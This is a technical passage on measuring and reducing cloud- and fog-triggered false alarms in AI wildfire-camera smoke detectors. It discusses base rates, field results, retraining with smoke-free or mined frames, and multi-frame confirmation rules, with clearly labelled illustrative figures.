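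Data from California allow a rough estimate of π. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, Cal Fire's Phillip SeLegue said ALERTCalifornia alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, or about ten a day. If each fire is visible to two cameras for 30 minutes before the alarm has served its purpose, there are 600 smoky frames a day, or 0.04 percent of the total. The table applies the results for YOLOv5s with noisy-OR, the best combination in Sandireddy's test, to this network.

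| Miss target | False alarm rate | True alarm frames a day | False alarm frames a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 540 | 7,200 | 7.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 570 | 17,280 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 594 | 96,480 | 0.6% |

In a test set with equal numbers of smoky and smoke-free pictures, almost 99 percent of the alarms from the detector in the middle row would be correct. On the camera network, with the same threshold and error rates, about 3 percent would be correct. For half the alarm frames to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04 percent.

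The assumed number of fires is uncertain. SeLegue also said, according to SecurityInfoWatch, that more than half of the 3,600 alerts came before any emergency call, which would be over 1,800. According to KBIA, he counted only 915 fires that the cameras detected before the public reported them. If only those 915 fires mattered, the share of alarm frames that are true in the middle row would drop to 0.8 percent. In SA Forestry's *Local wildfire detection system shines*, the head of a company that sells detection systems says the area around one test tower in Alberta has about 20 wildfires a year. If a single camera saw all of them for 30 minutes each, the share would rise to about 8 percent. Most alarm frames would be false in either case.

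An operator can also set the threshold by how many false alarms the staff can handle. Suppose they can handle 100 false alarm frames a day, or 0.007 percent of 1.44 million. With the conformal method, the tester sorts the scores of n smoke-free frames, takes the k-th highest, where k is about ⌊0.00007(n + 1)⌋, and raises an alarm only above that score. This takes more than 14,000 frames for k to reach 1, and many more for a stable threshold. The tester then measures the miss rate at that threshold. If it is too high, moving the threshold won't help, and the operator needs a better detector or a check against later frames.

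### Frames, camera-days and fires

The 17,280 false alarm frames would include repeated alarms from the same event. A fog bank that sits on a ridge for two hours and sets off the detector every minute produces 120 alarm frames, so 144 such fog banks would account for the whole day's total. A person could manage that if they could dismiss each fog bank once, but could not keep up with 17,280 isolated flickers on different cameras. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a tester should also group the alarms into episodes and count those.

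In the 2019 field test in Southern California, only 21 percent of the notifications showed real smoke, but the measured false alarm rate depends heavily on the unit counted. *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning* (Govil, Welch and colleagues, 2020) describes software that cut each frame into about 74 squares of 299 by 299 pixels and scored each square separately. We can use the paper's counts for 65 cameras over nine days to express the test's results in five ways.

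| Unit | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squares scoring above 0.5 | 5,273 of 13,568,602 | 0.04% |
| Frames that passed the alarm threshold | 1,873 of 184,160 | 1.0% |
| False notifications per camera-day | 391 in 585 camera-days | 0.67 |
| False notifications as a share of all notifications | 391 of 494 | 79% |
| False notifications per true one | 391 to 103 | 3.8 |

The first two rows include squares and frames with real smoke, so the false alarm rate per frame was below 1 percent. The last row understates the number of false notifications per fire, because several cameras sometimes reported the same fire.

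Even the 79 percent depends on the season. The nine days included dangerous Santa Ana winds, and the cameras produced 0.18 true notifications per camera-day. If they had produced only about 0.02, as in the 1,000-camera example, about 97 percent of notifications would have been false at the same false alarm rate.

Grouping reduced 1,873 frames to 494 notifications. After a notification, the software sent no more from that camera until an hour had passed without apparent smoke. However, this meant a fog bank that kept triggering the detector could have suppressed the notification of a real fire elsewhere in the same view.

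The miss rate also depends on whether one counts frames or fires. In *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires*, Ranadive, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial detector that missed 10 percent of smoky frames. In two months of use in 2022, it eventually found all 869 smoke events they counted, 60.5 percent within a minute and 86.9 percent within five. They don't explain how they would have learned of a fire that the system missed, so the perfect score deserves some doubt. But it is plausible that a missed frame often delays detection rather than causing a missed fire, since the plume keeps growing. If so, an operator who can accept a few minutes' delay can use a higher threshold than the miss rate per frame would suggest.

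### What camera networks have reported

Field figures for false alarms are scarce, and those that exist rarely use the same unit.

| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Govil and colleagues, Southern California, 2019 | 0.67 a day | False notifications per camera |
| ForestWatch, Alberta, 2005 report | Over 300 a day, later 10–30 | False alerts, number of cameras unclear |
| Pano AI, western United States, 2021 | 1.6%, later 0.37% | Unclear |
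| Ranadive and colleagues, 2022 | 7.5% | Smoke-free frames in a labelled test set |
| ALERTCalifornia, 2023 | 51 of 128 | Early alerts not confirmed as fires |

Govil and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on clouds, attributing most of their false notifications to cloud patterns without giving a percentage. Ranadive and colleagues name clouds, fog and industrial smoke as causes but don't count them either. So there is some support for treating cloud as the leading cause on one network in one autumn, but no good estimate of its share elsewhere.

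The second row comes from an earlier trial in Alberta, cited by Govil and colleagues, which had 10 to 30 false alerts a day. They compare this with about 0.66 a day per camera for their own system and conclude that theirs is at least ten times better. That holds only if the Alberta figure comes from a single camera. Their system raised 43 false notifications a day across all 65 cameras. They also report that Cal Fire and other Californian agencies abandoned ForestWatch because of its false detections.

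*360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2022), by the electricity industry research institute EPRI, describes a 2021 trial of Pano AI's cameras with two utilities. The "false positive rate" fell from about 1.6 percent in late July to 0.37 percent in early October, but EPRI doesn't define it. If it is the share of camera rotations that produce a false alarm, 0.37 percent would mean about five false alarms per camera every day, since each camera rotates once a minute. If it is the share of alerts that are false, only one alert in 270 would be false. EPRI credits the fall to better models, though a change in the weather between July and October could have contributed. Running the July and October models on the same pictures would separate the effect of the models from that of the weather.

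When people screen the alerts first, the customer doesn't see the errors they remove. In the same trial, Pano AI's staff removed false alarms from industrial smoke, geysers and dust before the utilities saw them, and more than 90 percent of the 50 or so alerts that remained were correct. That figure measures the software and the staff together, so a utility can't use it to work out how many people it would need to do the screening itself.

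According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023), in its first two months California's system alerted Cal Fire to 128 incidents before any emergency call, and 77 proved to be fires. Some of the other 51 may have been real smoke that died out, so they can't all be counted as software false alarms. The 128 incidents exclude alerts that came after a call.

Ranadive and colleagues measured their 7.5 percent false alarm rate on 29,210 frames labelled smoke-free, not during normal use. In the full test set, 83 percent of the alarms were true because 29 percent of the frames contained smoke. With the same error rates, the 1,000-camera example would produce about 108,000 false alarm frames a day, and only 0.5 percent of the alarms would be true.

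The fairest way to compare systems is to point them at the same landscape in the same weather. FPInnovations, a Canadian forestry research organisation, helped run such a trial in 2022, with six commercial systems on one lookout tower in Alberta. False alarms should not be the only criterion, however. PG&E's *Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* (2024) describes how the Californian utility tried three vendors' software on 160 cameras and selected none. The systems found fires consistently, but they were not consistently faster than existing methods and often located fires too imprecisely.

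### Breaking the results down by weather

A benchmark's false alarm rate may not carry over to a camera because the mix of pictures differs. D-Fire includes pictures of bedrooms, and a mountain camera records far more fog than a general collection contains. Govil and colleagues deliberately filled their test set with difficult pictures of clouds and fog, and their model raised a false alarm on 8 of the 150 smoke-free pictures, or 5.3 percent. The rate was below 1 percent in the field, over an ordinary week or so of footage.

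Reporting the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of weather makes the results easier to apply elsewhere. *A Deep Learning Based Object Identification System for Forest Fire Detection* partly does this by counting correct rejections separately for pictures with clouds and pictures with nothing marked in them. Its false-positive count is less helpful because it includes smoke detections whose boxes have an IoU below 0.33, so a badly placed box on a real plume can count as a false alarm.

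A tester can do the same with a few more categories. Someone labels the weather in every smoke-free frame before seeing the model's output, ideally with a second person labelling a sample to check that the categories are clear. Low cloud touching the terrain should have its own category, since it seems to cause more trouble than cloud high in the sky. The results might look like this:

| Weather (invented figures) | Frames in the test | False alarms | Rate | Share of frames at a foggier site |
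|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% | 50% |
| High cloud | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Low cloud on the terrain | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | 15% |
| Fog or haze | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 100% |

Low cloud and fog make up 10 percent of these frames and cause 70 percent of the false alarms. For the foggier site, the tester multiplies each rate by that site's share of the weather and adds up the results:

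0.5 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.15 × 5% = 1.85%.

The expected rate more than doubles even though the detector has not changed. The calculation assumes that fog at the new site looks much like fog at the old one, so the result is worth checking against a few days of local footage.

The rarest categories usually matter most and have the weakest evidence. The 36 alarms in low cloud may come from three mornings on two cameras, in which case the true rate could easily be 2 or 15 percent instead of the measured 6. The table should also list how many cameras and days each row covers, and the tester should collect extra frames in bad weather until those rows cover a reasonable number of both. Extra foggy frames don't distort the overall rate as long as the tester weights each category by its true share of frames in normal use.

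The same table for smoky frames shows how often the detector misses smoke in each kind of weather, which matters if the operator wants to raise the threshold in fog. Govil and colleagues adjusted the threshold without labelling the weather. They noticed that certain squares on certain cameras scored high at the same time of day, probably because of recurring fog, haze or reflected sunlight. For each square, their software took the highest score M from the previous three days, within a two-hour window around the current time, and set the threshold to (M + 1)/2. A square that had reached 0.4 on a foggy morning then needed 0.7 to raise an alarm.

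This removed 30 percent of the false positives, according to the paper. An undated set of slides by Govil, *Machine Learning based Smoke Detection*, puts the reduction at 60 percent. Neither source reports how many real plumes the higher threshold would have caused the detector to miss. Those plumes would be in the places and at the hours where fog already makes smoke hard to see, so a tester who copies the method should measure the miss rate there before and after raising the threshold.

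## Changing the training data

Most smoke datasets contain few pictures of clouds without smoke, so the obvious way to reduce false alarms from clouds is to retrain the classifier with more such pictures. A developer can add ordinary smoke-free pictures or frames that have already fooled the model, paste clouds into existing frames, or optimize artificial clouds to fool the model. Some evidence suggests that real smoke-free pictures reduce false alarms, but the case for pasted and optimized clouds is still mostly theoretical.

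All of these changes can lower the false alarm rate simply by making the model report fewer detections overall. An operator can get the same effect without retraining by raising the confidence threshold, so a fall in false alarms is weak evidence of a better model unless the miss rate has stayed the same.

### Smoke-free pictures

The simplest change is to add pictures with no smoke and no marked boxes. Any box the detector draws in such a picture counts as an error, so training lowers the detector's score for whatever it boxed.

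The NEMO collection, which Ide and Yang later used to train their detectors, is an early example. In *Nemo*, Yazdi, Qin and colleagues (2022) found that their first detectors raised many false alarms on a difficult set of smoke-free pictures. According to Dataset Ninja's *NEMO Dataset*, the team hand-picked these 100 pictures because haze, dust, fog or glare made them easy to mistake for smoke. Ide and Yang report that the team then added 260 random background pictures from the internet and 116 collages combining smoky and smoke-free scenes. Yazdi and colleagues credit the collages with significantly reducing false alarms for all their models, which included one transformer and two convolutional detectors.

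The direction of that result is believable because detectors of different designs all improved, but its size is harder to estimate from only 100 pictures. Suppose, hypothetically, that retraining removed ten false alarms and added four. The rate would fall by six percentage points, but McNemar's test would give 6²/14 = 2.6, so the drop could be due to chance.

Some detection software cannot use pictures without bounding boxes, so the NEMO team made a version of its dataset in which the empty pictures carry a dummy annotation. Developers should also count the smoke-free pictures in whatever copy they download. In the copy that Dataset Ninja distributes, only four of the 2,934 pictures have no boxes.

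Adding smoke-free pictures also makes smoke rarer in the training data, which lowers scores even if the model learns nothing about clouds. If a classifier's score behaves like a probability, and the share of smoky training pictures changes from π₁ to π₂, the odds of smoke that it gives each picture change by the factor

[π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)].

Reducing the share of training pictures with smoke from 90 percent to 50 percent multiplies the classifier's odds of smoke by 1/9. A cloud that used to score 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, now has odds of 4 to 9 and scores 0.31. It no longer sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5, but neither does a faint plume that used to score 0.8. The pictures still rank in the same order, so lowering the threshold to restore the old miss rate also brings back the false alarms. The effect should be weaker in a detector, which already learns from the smoke-free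 parts of smoky pictures.

### Hard-negative mining

Random backgrounds are an inefficient way to teach a model about clouds, because the model already handles most of them. With the usual training error for a smoke-free picture, −ln(1 − s), a picture that scores s = 0.02 contributes 0.02 and one that scores 0.9 contributes 2.3. One difficult picture therefore counts for as much as 114 easy ones. Hard-negative mining looks for the difficult ones:

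1. Run the current model on many frames that should contain no smoke, and keep every frame that scores above a fairly low threshold, such as 0.2.
2. Group the frames that come from the same event and keep a few from each, so that one long fog bank doesn't dominate.
3. Have someone check each frame for real smoke, using later frames and fire records, and set aside the doubtful ones.
4. Label the rest as smoke-free and note the cause, such as low cloud, fog, steam or dust.
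5. Add them to the original training data, retrain, and reset the threshold to give the old miss rate.
6. Repeat with new frames, because the retrained model will make different mistakes.

A working camera network produces false alarms in normal operation, and these can be used as training data. The 2019 field test in Southern California had 0.67 false notifications per camera per day. At that rate, 50 cameras would produce about 1,000 in a month.

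The check for real smoke is important because mining collects labelling errors along with clouds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 100,000 frames labelled smoke-free contain distant smoke that nobody noticed. If the model raises an alarm on 1 percent of the truly smoke-free frames and 80 percent of the smoky ones, mining collects about 1,000 false alarms and 40 real plumes. The share of frames with real smoke rises from 0.05 percent in the original set to almost 4 percent in the mined set. Retraining on the mined frames without checking them would teach the model to ignore the small, early plumes it had correctly detected.

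The same thing can happen inside a single picture. Many training programs choose difficult regions automatically at each step, a method called online hard example mining. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Wildfire Smoke Detection System*, point out that smoke has no clear boundary, so an annotator's box often leaves out thin smoke at the edge of the plume. A region covering that smoke counts as background, and also as difficult because it looks like smoke. In smoky pictures, most of the "hard negatives" that the program selects can be thin smoke labelled as background.

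As a remedy, Wang and colleagues take only a few background regions from pictures with smoke and do their mining in pictures without any. The main benefit they claim is that the detector misses less of the real smoke. They tested it on 50,735 images. Because 93 percent of these contain no smoke and many show objects that resemble it, the test is better suited than most to studying false alarms. However, they also redesigned the network, so the improvement they report for the complete system cannot all be attributed to the mining.

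Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when someone has marked a cloud as smoke. In *How Good Is Your Ground Truth?*, Voxel51, a company that makes dataset inspection software, audited Pyro-SDIS, a collection of frames from fixed wildfire cameras. It found 85 smoke boxes, out of about 32,000, that two independent models did not support. These boxes are candidates for review, but deleting them automatically would be a mistake because both models can miss a faint plume that a careful annotator found.

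### Clouds in recent datasets

Few collections make it easy to find the cloudy pictures. *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews fire and smoke datasets, which mostly use labels such as "fire", "smoke" and "no fire". A developer has to look through the "no fire" pictures to find out which show fog and which show blue sky.

Newer datasets are larger but differ widely in how many smoke-free pictures they include. Pyro-SDIS has 5,499 among its 33,636 frames, or 16 percent. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* presents MultiNatSmoke, a set of 70,818 smoke images with no category for hillsides with cloud and no fire. For the Australian part, the team kept only frames from periods of active burning, although for some planned burns they had pointed the camera at the site before ignition. Those earlier frames would have made excellent negatives because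 they showed the same hillside in similar light, with no smoke yet from the burn.

The GWFP collection has a separate class for fog and smoke-like wisps. Its set for training still-image classifiers has 27,200 general negatives and 26,000 smoke pictures, but *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* does not list the fog class as part of that set. The developers prepared 7,230 fog examples from pairs of frames, which let a model use movement as well as appearance. They tested a two-stage system triggered by motion and report a false alarm rate of 0.40 percent and a detection rate of 77.94 percent on the fog subset.

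The false alarm rate is impressive, but the experiment doesn't show how much the fog pictures contributed, because it didn't test a version of the system trained without them. The developers write that motion was necessary to suppress false alarms in fog, so still pictures of fog may not have been enough. They also say the fog test contained only negatives, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate. If that rate refers to real fires, the system missed 22 percent of them.

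Sage Continuum's *smoke detection*, an undated page from a project that runs AI models on networked cameras and sensors, comes closer to a controlled comparison. The developers trained smoke classifiers with three groupings of the classes and got the best results by keeping smoke and cloud separate and merging sky, ground and horizon into "other". This makes sense, since a model with a "cloud" class has to learn what separates cloud from smoke, while one with a single "no smoke" class can get most of its training pictures right by recognising rock and sky. But the developers call the miss rate their most important measure because they wanted to reduce false alarms, which confuses missed smoke with false alarms. The result justifies little more than trying a cloud class, which needs only new labels on existing pictures.

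### WARP's four proposals

Ide and Yang end their paper on WARP by proposing four ways to change the training data. They did not retrain either detector with any of them. They write in the abstract that the techniques "improve model precision and robustness", but in the conclusion they leave a detailed analysis to future studies. The proposals are therefore hypotheses, and some look more promising than others.

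One change is to add random grain to training pictures, at noise levels from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the formula from the noise test. This should make a detector less sensitive to poor transmission and camera noise, and it might prevent the mistakes with clouds that both detectors made in noisy pictures. It teaches the detector nothing new about clouds in clean pictures. Strong grain can also hide a faint plume whose box stays in the training data. At a noise level of 0.4, a plume that was 0.05 brighter than its background is only 0.03 brighter, while the grain has a standard deviation of 0.08 if the picture's pixel values have one of 0.2. The detector is then trained to report smoke where very little is visible, which could cause false alarms.

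They also suggest pasting clouds into the middle strip of the picture, where most of their detectors' wrong boxes appeared, and into the sky for variety. Of the four proposals, this one addresses the cloud problem most directly. But anyone who retrains with WARP's single cumulus cloud and then runs WARP again will mostly measure whether the detector has memorised that cloud. A fair test needs many clouds for training and different ones for testing.

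Collages, the third proposal, have the best support because of NEMO, though Yang co-wrote both papers. A collage shows the detector smoky and smoke-free scenes side by side, at new sizes and positions. But it also shrinks everything, so a plume 14 pixels wide becomes 7 pixels wide in a two-by-two collage. Ide and Yang acknowledge this drawback and offer the fourth proposal partly as a remedy.

That proposal is to cut each frame into quarters. The 66-pixel plume that shrank to 14 pixels in the earlier example would shrink only to about 28 pixels in a quarter of the frame. Quarters without smoke also become extra negatives from the same camera and weather as the smoky ones. But the horizontal cut runs through the middle of the frame, where most of the smoke in these images appears, so it will split many plumes between an upper and a lower quarter. A developer who drops the smaller piece of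 a split box will label a strip of real smoke as background. Overlapping crops, or a cut placed away from the boxes, would avoid this. Ide and Yang describe the method for the frames they used as their test set, so anyone who trains on those crops needs a different test set.

### What a pasted cloud teaches

Pasting clouds into pictures gives a developer as many cloudy pictures as they want, but the model may learn to recognize signs of pasting instead of clouds. If every picture with a pasted cloud has the label "no smoke", a slightly unnatural edge around the cloud predicts the label perfectly. A model that learns to ignore anything with such an edge will do extremely well on a test with pasted clouds but no better than before on real ones.

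The developer can prevent this by making the edge uninformative. For every 1,000 pasted clouds, they could paste in 1,000 pieces of local background and 1,000 cut-outs of real smoke, using the same blending for all three and labeling the smoke cut-outs as smoke. They should also paste some of the clouds into frames with real plumes, so that the model doesn't learn that a cloud rules out a fire.

Work on artificial smoke suggests how well training on pasted material might carry over to real pictures. *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* reports that synthetic smoke differed so much from real smoke that using the synthetic pictures directly was impractical. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* recounts an earlier result in which models trained on 1,000 real and 4,000 synthetic smoke pictures did better than models trained on more than 70,000 synthetic pictures alone. *Enhancing wildfire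 detection* describes using a generator to make 13,400 training pictures, with one component devoted to making the smoke consistent with the forest behind it. None of this work covers clouds as negatives, which may be an easier task because the model only has to learn not to report them. Still, the result with 1,000 real pictures is a good reason to mix pasted clouds with real ones.

Half-transparent clouds carry a different risk. Thin white cloud and thin smoke can produce the same pixel values, so a model trained on thousands of thin clouds labelled "no smoke" may learn to give faint smoke the same label. The overall miss rate can obscure this problem. If faint plumes make up 10 percent of the smoky test frames and the model's miss rate on them doubles from 30 to 60 percent (invented figures), the overall miss rate rises by only three percentage points. A developer should report results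 for faint plumes separately, add more of them to the training data along with the clouds, and leave out any cut-out that an experienced analyst would call smoke.

### Training on optimised patterns

A developer can also let a computer search for the clouds that fool the model most and train on those. The method is called adversarial training, and the developer looks for model parameters θ that achieve

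min_θ E[ max_v L(f_θ(x + v), y) ].

Here x + v is a picture x with an artificial cloud v added to it, y is the correct label, f_θ is the model and L measures its error. The inner step searches for the most harmful cloud within set limits on shape, thickness and position. The outer step adjusts the model to classify that picture correctly. The search has to start again as the model changes, because clouds tuned against an earlier version become less effective. If each search takes ten steps and each step uses about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual.

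Training a smoke detector on tuned clouds carries an extra risk of wrong labels. In the satellite experiments described earlier, fog did not change the correct answer, because a golf course under fog is still a golf course. But a search for the cloud that the detector is most likely to classify as smoke may produce one that also looks like smoke to people. Labelling that image "no smoke" teaches the detector to miss fires. Analysts should look at a sample of the tuned clouds, and if they would have reported many of them as smoke, the developer should tighten the limits on the search.

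Whether the gains carry over to real clouds probably depends on those limits. A search confined to smooth, white, cloud-like veils trains the model on something close to real thin cloud, whereas one that can adjust individual pixels is more likely to teach it to resist pixel patterns that no camera will record. The mismatch that Mei and colleagues found between robustness to fog and robustness to optimised attacks also suggests this, though they did not train any models on tuned fog.

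It is also uncertain whether the model would resist patterns it hasn't seen. Tuned clouds left over from training would be too easy a test. After training, the developer should run a new search against the final model, then repeat it with a different cloud generator. If the model resists only clouds from the generator used in training, it has learned that generator's style. An operator whose problem is ordinary weather can skip all this and collect images of real clouds instead.

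### An experiment that would show a real gain

The way a developer divides pictures between training and validation can spoil a test of new training data. Voxel51 found a near-duplicate rate of 95 percent between the training and validation parts of Pyro-SDIS. The pairs come from fixed cameras that photographed the same places days or weeks apart. Voxel51 does not regard this as data leakage, because no exact duplicate appears in both parts, but it recommends removing near-duplicates and dividing the pictures by camera. Near-duplicates can still distort a test of false alarms, since a model can learn that a particular ridge often has fog on it without learning to recognize fog.

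The GWFP team split their images and videos into training and test sets before cutting them into overlapping squares, so squares from the same frame never ended up in both sets. Images from the same camera still could. When the team tested the GWFP-trained models on a different collection, FlameVision, accuracy fell from 95.0 to 82.3 percent for ResNet18, a standard network, and from 95.2 to 91.9 percent for their best model.

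The model's familiarity with a camera is useful if the operator will only watch that camera, and the developer can then train on earlier months and test on later ones. But a model that has learned to ignore white plumes above a power station may also ignore a fire there, so the test should include smoke cut-outs pasted at that spot.

To support a claim about new places, the developer should divide the cameras into three groups, one for training and mining, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. The developer should then compare several versions of the model, all with the same starting point and number of training steps. Every version except the one with the original data should get the same number of extra pictures. The developer should train each version at least three times with different random starts, because two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect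 under study. The developer then sets each model's threshold to give the same miss rate and checks on the test cameras that the miss rates match.

The results might look like this, with every model missing 5 percent of the smoky frames:

| Training data (invented results) | False alarms on pasted clouds | False alarms on real low cloud, new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 6.0% |
| Plus random smoke-free frames | 12% | 5.6% |
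| Plus neutral patches | 5% | 5.5% |
| Plus pasted clouds | 1% | 5.2% |
| Plus mined real clouds | 9% | 3.1% |

Training on pasted clouds greatly improves results in the paste test, but training on neutral patches, which don't look like cloud, produces most of the same improvement, so the models have mainly learned to discount pasted objects. On real clouds, these two models perform nearly equally, and neither is much better than the model trained with random smoke-free frames. Only training on mined clouds clearly improves results on real clouds, even though that model does worse in the paste test than the two trained on pasted patches.

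A gain of that size takes a fairly large test to confirm. A developer needs about 750 independent frames of low cloud for each model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a false alarm rate of 6 percent from one of 3 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each camera supplies 20 frames and the similarity between them is ρ = 0.2, the formula for grouped samples raises this to about 3,600 frames from 180 cameras. Running all the models on the same frames reduces the number, but a developer with ten spare cameras can still expect to confirm only a very large improvement.

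## Checking an alarm against later frames and other evidence

Retraining can't teach a model to separate smoke from cloud when the two look the same in a single frame. An operator can leave the detector sensitive and check each alarm against something the detector did not see, such as the next few frames or the view from another camera. Some of these checks look promising, but few researchers have measured how they affect false alarms from clouds.

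### What a second check does to the two error rates

In a two-stage system, a first model proposes suspicious regions, and a second check accepts or rejects each one. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an airborne infrared system of this kind. Its first network crops out suspicious regions. The second scores each crop by comparing it with the same region in an earlier frame without a fire, and the system reports a detection if the score exceeds a threshold.

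A later check can only reject alarms, so it cannot recover anything the first model misses. *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (Mirrashid, Khoshbin and colleagues, 2026; first published by a journal in 2023) uses three stages. Simple tests of colour and motion pick out candidate regions, a YOLOv5 detector examines them, and a video model makes the final decision. The detector missed a quarter of the smoke objects in its test, and the video model cannot recover them. The first model should therefore have a low threshold.

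Let f be the first model's false alarm rate and m its miss rate. Let g be the share of its false alarms that the second check lets through, and r the share of its correct alarms that the second check rejects. For the whole system,

false alarm rate = f × g,

miss rate = m + (1 − m) × r.

In the earlier example of a network of 1,000 cameras, the detector raised false alarms on 6.7 percent of smoke-free frames, or 96,480 frames a day, when its threshold was set to miss 1 percent of smoky frames. Suppose a second check lets through 5 percent of these false alarms and rejects 4 percent of the real smoke the detector finds (both figures are invented). The false alarm rate falls to 0.34 percent, or 4,824 frames a day, and the miss rate rises to 5.0 percent. Without the second check, the detector produced 17,280 false alarms a day when set to miss 5 percent, so adding the check gives almost three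 quarters fewer false alarms at the same miss rate.

The result depends heavily on g, which is easy to get wrong. A tester might run the second model on ordinary smoke-free frames, find that it raises a false alarm on 5 percent of them, and use that figure. This assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. If both have trouble with clouds, they don't:

| Weather (invented figures) | Share of frames | First model alarms | Second model alarms | Both alarm |
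|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud or fog | 10% | 49% | 41% | 20.1% |
| Everything else | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| All | 100% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

Even if the models make errors independently within each kind of weather, they both raise a false alarm on 2.0 percent of all frames, six times the rate given by simple multiplication. That is about 29,000 frames a day, so the operator would have done better to raise the first model's threshold and skip the second check.

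The true value of g in this example is 30 percent, and a tester can find it only by running the second check on the first model's own false alarms. The test set of Wang and colleagues has suitable pictures, because they filled it with smoke-free ones that standard detectors had wrongly flagged. Shared weaknesses do less harm to the miss rate, because if the second check rejects mostly faint plumes that the first model had already missed, the system misses few additional plumes.

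### Waiting for later frames

Later frames are the most obvious evidence to check, since smoke keeps rising from one place while most clouds move on. The FIgLib collection made this much easier to study. Dewangan and colleagues describe 315 fire sequences from 101 fixed cameras in Southern California, recorded between 2016 and 2021. A typical sequence has one image a minute, from 40 minutes before the fire started to 40 minutes after, so it shows the same hillside with and without smoke, often in similar weather.

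SmokeyNet, which Dewangan and colleagues trained on these sequences, takes the current frame and the previous one as input. It cuts each frame into 45 overlapping squares, and a convolutional network summarises each square. A second network combines each square's summary with that of the same square a minute earlier. A transformer then compares the squares with one another and produces a score for the whole picture. They also cropped off the top quarter of each frame, well above the horizon, to reduce false alarms from clouds. Cropping is a simple way to remove clouds high in the sky, but it leaves those on a ridge. SmokeyNet still made systematic errors on low clouds, so two frames a minute apart were not enough to solve the problem.

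A confirmation rule is simpler and needs no new network. The system runs an ordinary detector on every frame and raises an alarm only when the detector marks roughly the same place several times in a row. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) tested such a rule on 49 short videos from the FIRESENSE collection. The system first discards boxes with a low confidence, an implausible size or the wrong colour. It then compares the remaining boxes from frame to frame by their overlap (IoU) and accepts a detection that persists over several consecutive frames.

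| FIRESENSE videos | Any detection in any frame | With filters and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on 24 videos with fire or smoke | 24 (100%) | 23 (96%) |
| Alarms on 25 videos without either | 13 (52%) | 1 (4%) |

The system removed 12 of 13 false alarms and lost only one real event. But one false alarm in 25 videos is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 percent. The evidence for smoke is even weaker. Dumitru and Spînu report that false alarms fell from 69 to 6 percent for fire and from 22 to 0 percent for smoke. Those percentages fit 16 fire-free videos and nine smoke-free ones. If so, the rule removed only two false smoke alarms.

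The starting figure of 52 percent also exaggerates how often the detector was wrong, because a single bad frame made the whole video count as a false alarm. If a detector raised false alarms at random on only 0.15 percent of frames, about 53 percent of 500-frame videos would still contain at least one. A confirmation rule removes almost all isolated false alarms, but it may not help with a cloud, which looks much the same from one frame to the next. The comparison does not isolate the effect of waiting either, because the final system includes the other filters.

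The time between frames therefore matters as much as their number. Five frames cover four minutes at one frame a minute, but less than half a second at ten frames a second, when hardly any clouds will have changed.

### The cost in minutes

A rule that needs k detections in a row adds at least k − 1 intervals between frames to the time before an alarm. At one frame a minute, three detections in a row cost at least two minutes. The real delay is longer, because a detector often misses a young plume in some frames and the count then starts again. If the detector finds the plume in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of frames until the first run of k detections is

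(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ).

For p = 0.5 and k = 3, this gives 14 frames, compared with two for a single detection. A looser rule requires any three detections, consecutive or not, and takes 3/p frames on average.

| Chance of finding the plume in one frame | Added delay, three in a row | Added delay, any three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 70% | 5.0 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 50% | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |

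These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume a camera that takes one frame a minute. Dumitru and Spînu do not report the delay in minutes. A growing plume becomes easier to find, which shortens the wait. Even so, the strict rule is a bad choice for faint smoke. The forgiving rule, limited to about the last ten minutes, is a better starting point for an operator who wants confirmation.

### Drift, growth and fog that stays

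A cloud is more likely to pass the rule if it moves only a short distance between frames relative to its width. Suppose a cloud ten kilometres away drifts across the view at five metres a second. In a minute it moves 300 metres, which is about 60 pixels in a frame 3,072 pixels wide that spans 90 degrees. If the cloud is 60 pixels wide, its old and new boxes do not overlap, so a rule based on IoU rejects it. If it is 300 pixels wide, the boxes have an IoU of 0.67 and the cloud counts as confirmed.

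A more careful rule would follow the object for several minutes and check whether its lower end stays in place while the rest grows. Most drifting clouds should fail that test. But some clouds form on a summit and stay there, and a ridge can hide the base of a real plume. None of the sequence studies described here reports how well growth or a fixed origin separates smoke from cloud.

Fog is the hardest case. If the system required three detections in a row, it would remove two frames from each of the 144 fog banks in the earlier example, or 288 of the 17,280 false alarm frames. It would still raise all 144 false alarms.

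The video model of Mirrashid and colleagues looks at 16 frames spaced eight apart, which span about five seconds of ordinary video, long enough to tell a flame from a street light. On a camera that takes one frame a minute, 16 frames with the same spacing would span two hours. An operator would have to retrain a model trained on video, using sequences like those in FIgLib, before using it on such a slow camera.

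### Comparing with an earlier clear frame

Comparing an alarm with an earlier frame causes no delay because that frame is already in the archive. It shows the hillside before the alarm, so the comparison can rule out anything that was already there, including rock faces, steam vents and fog that had arrived hours earlier.

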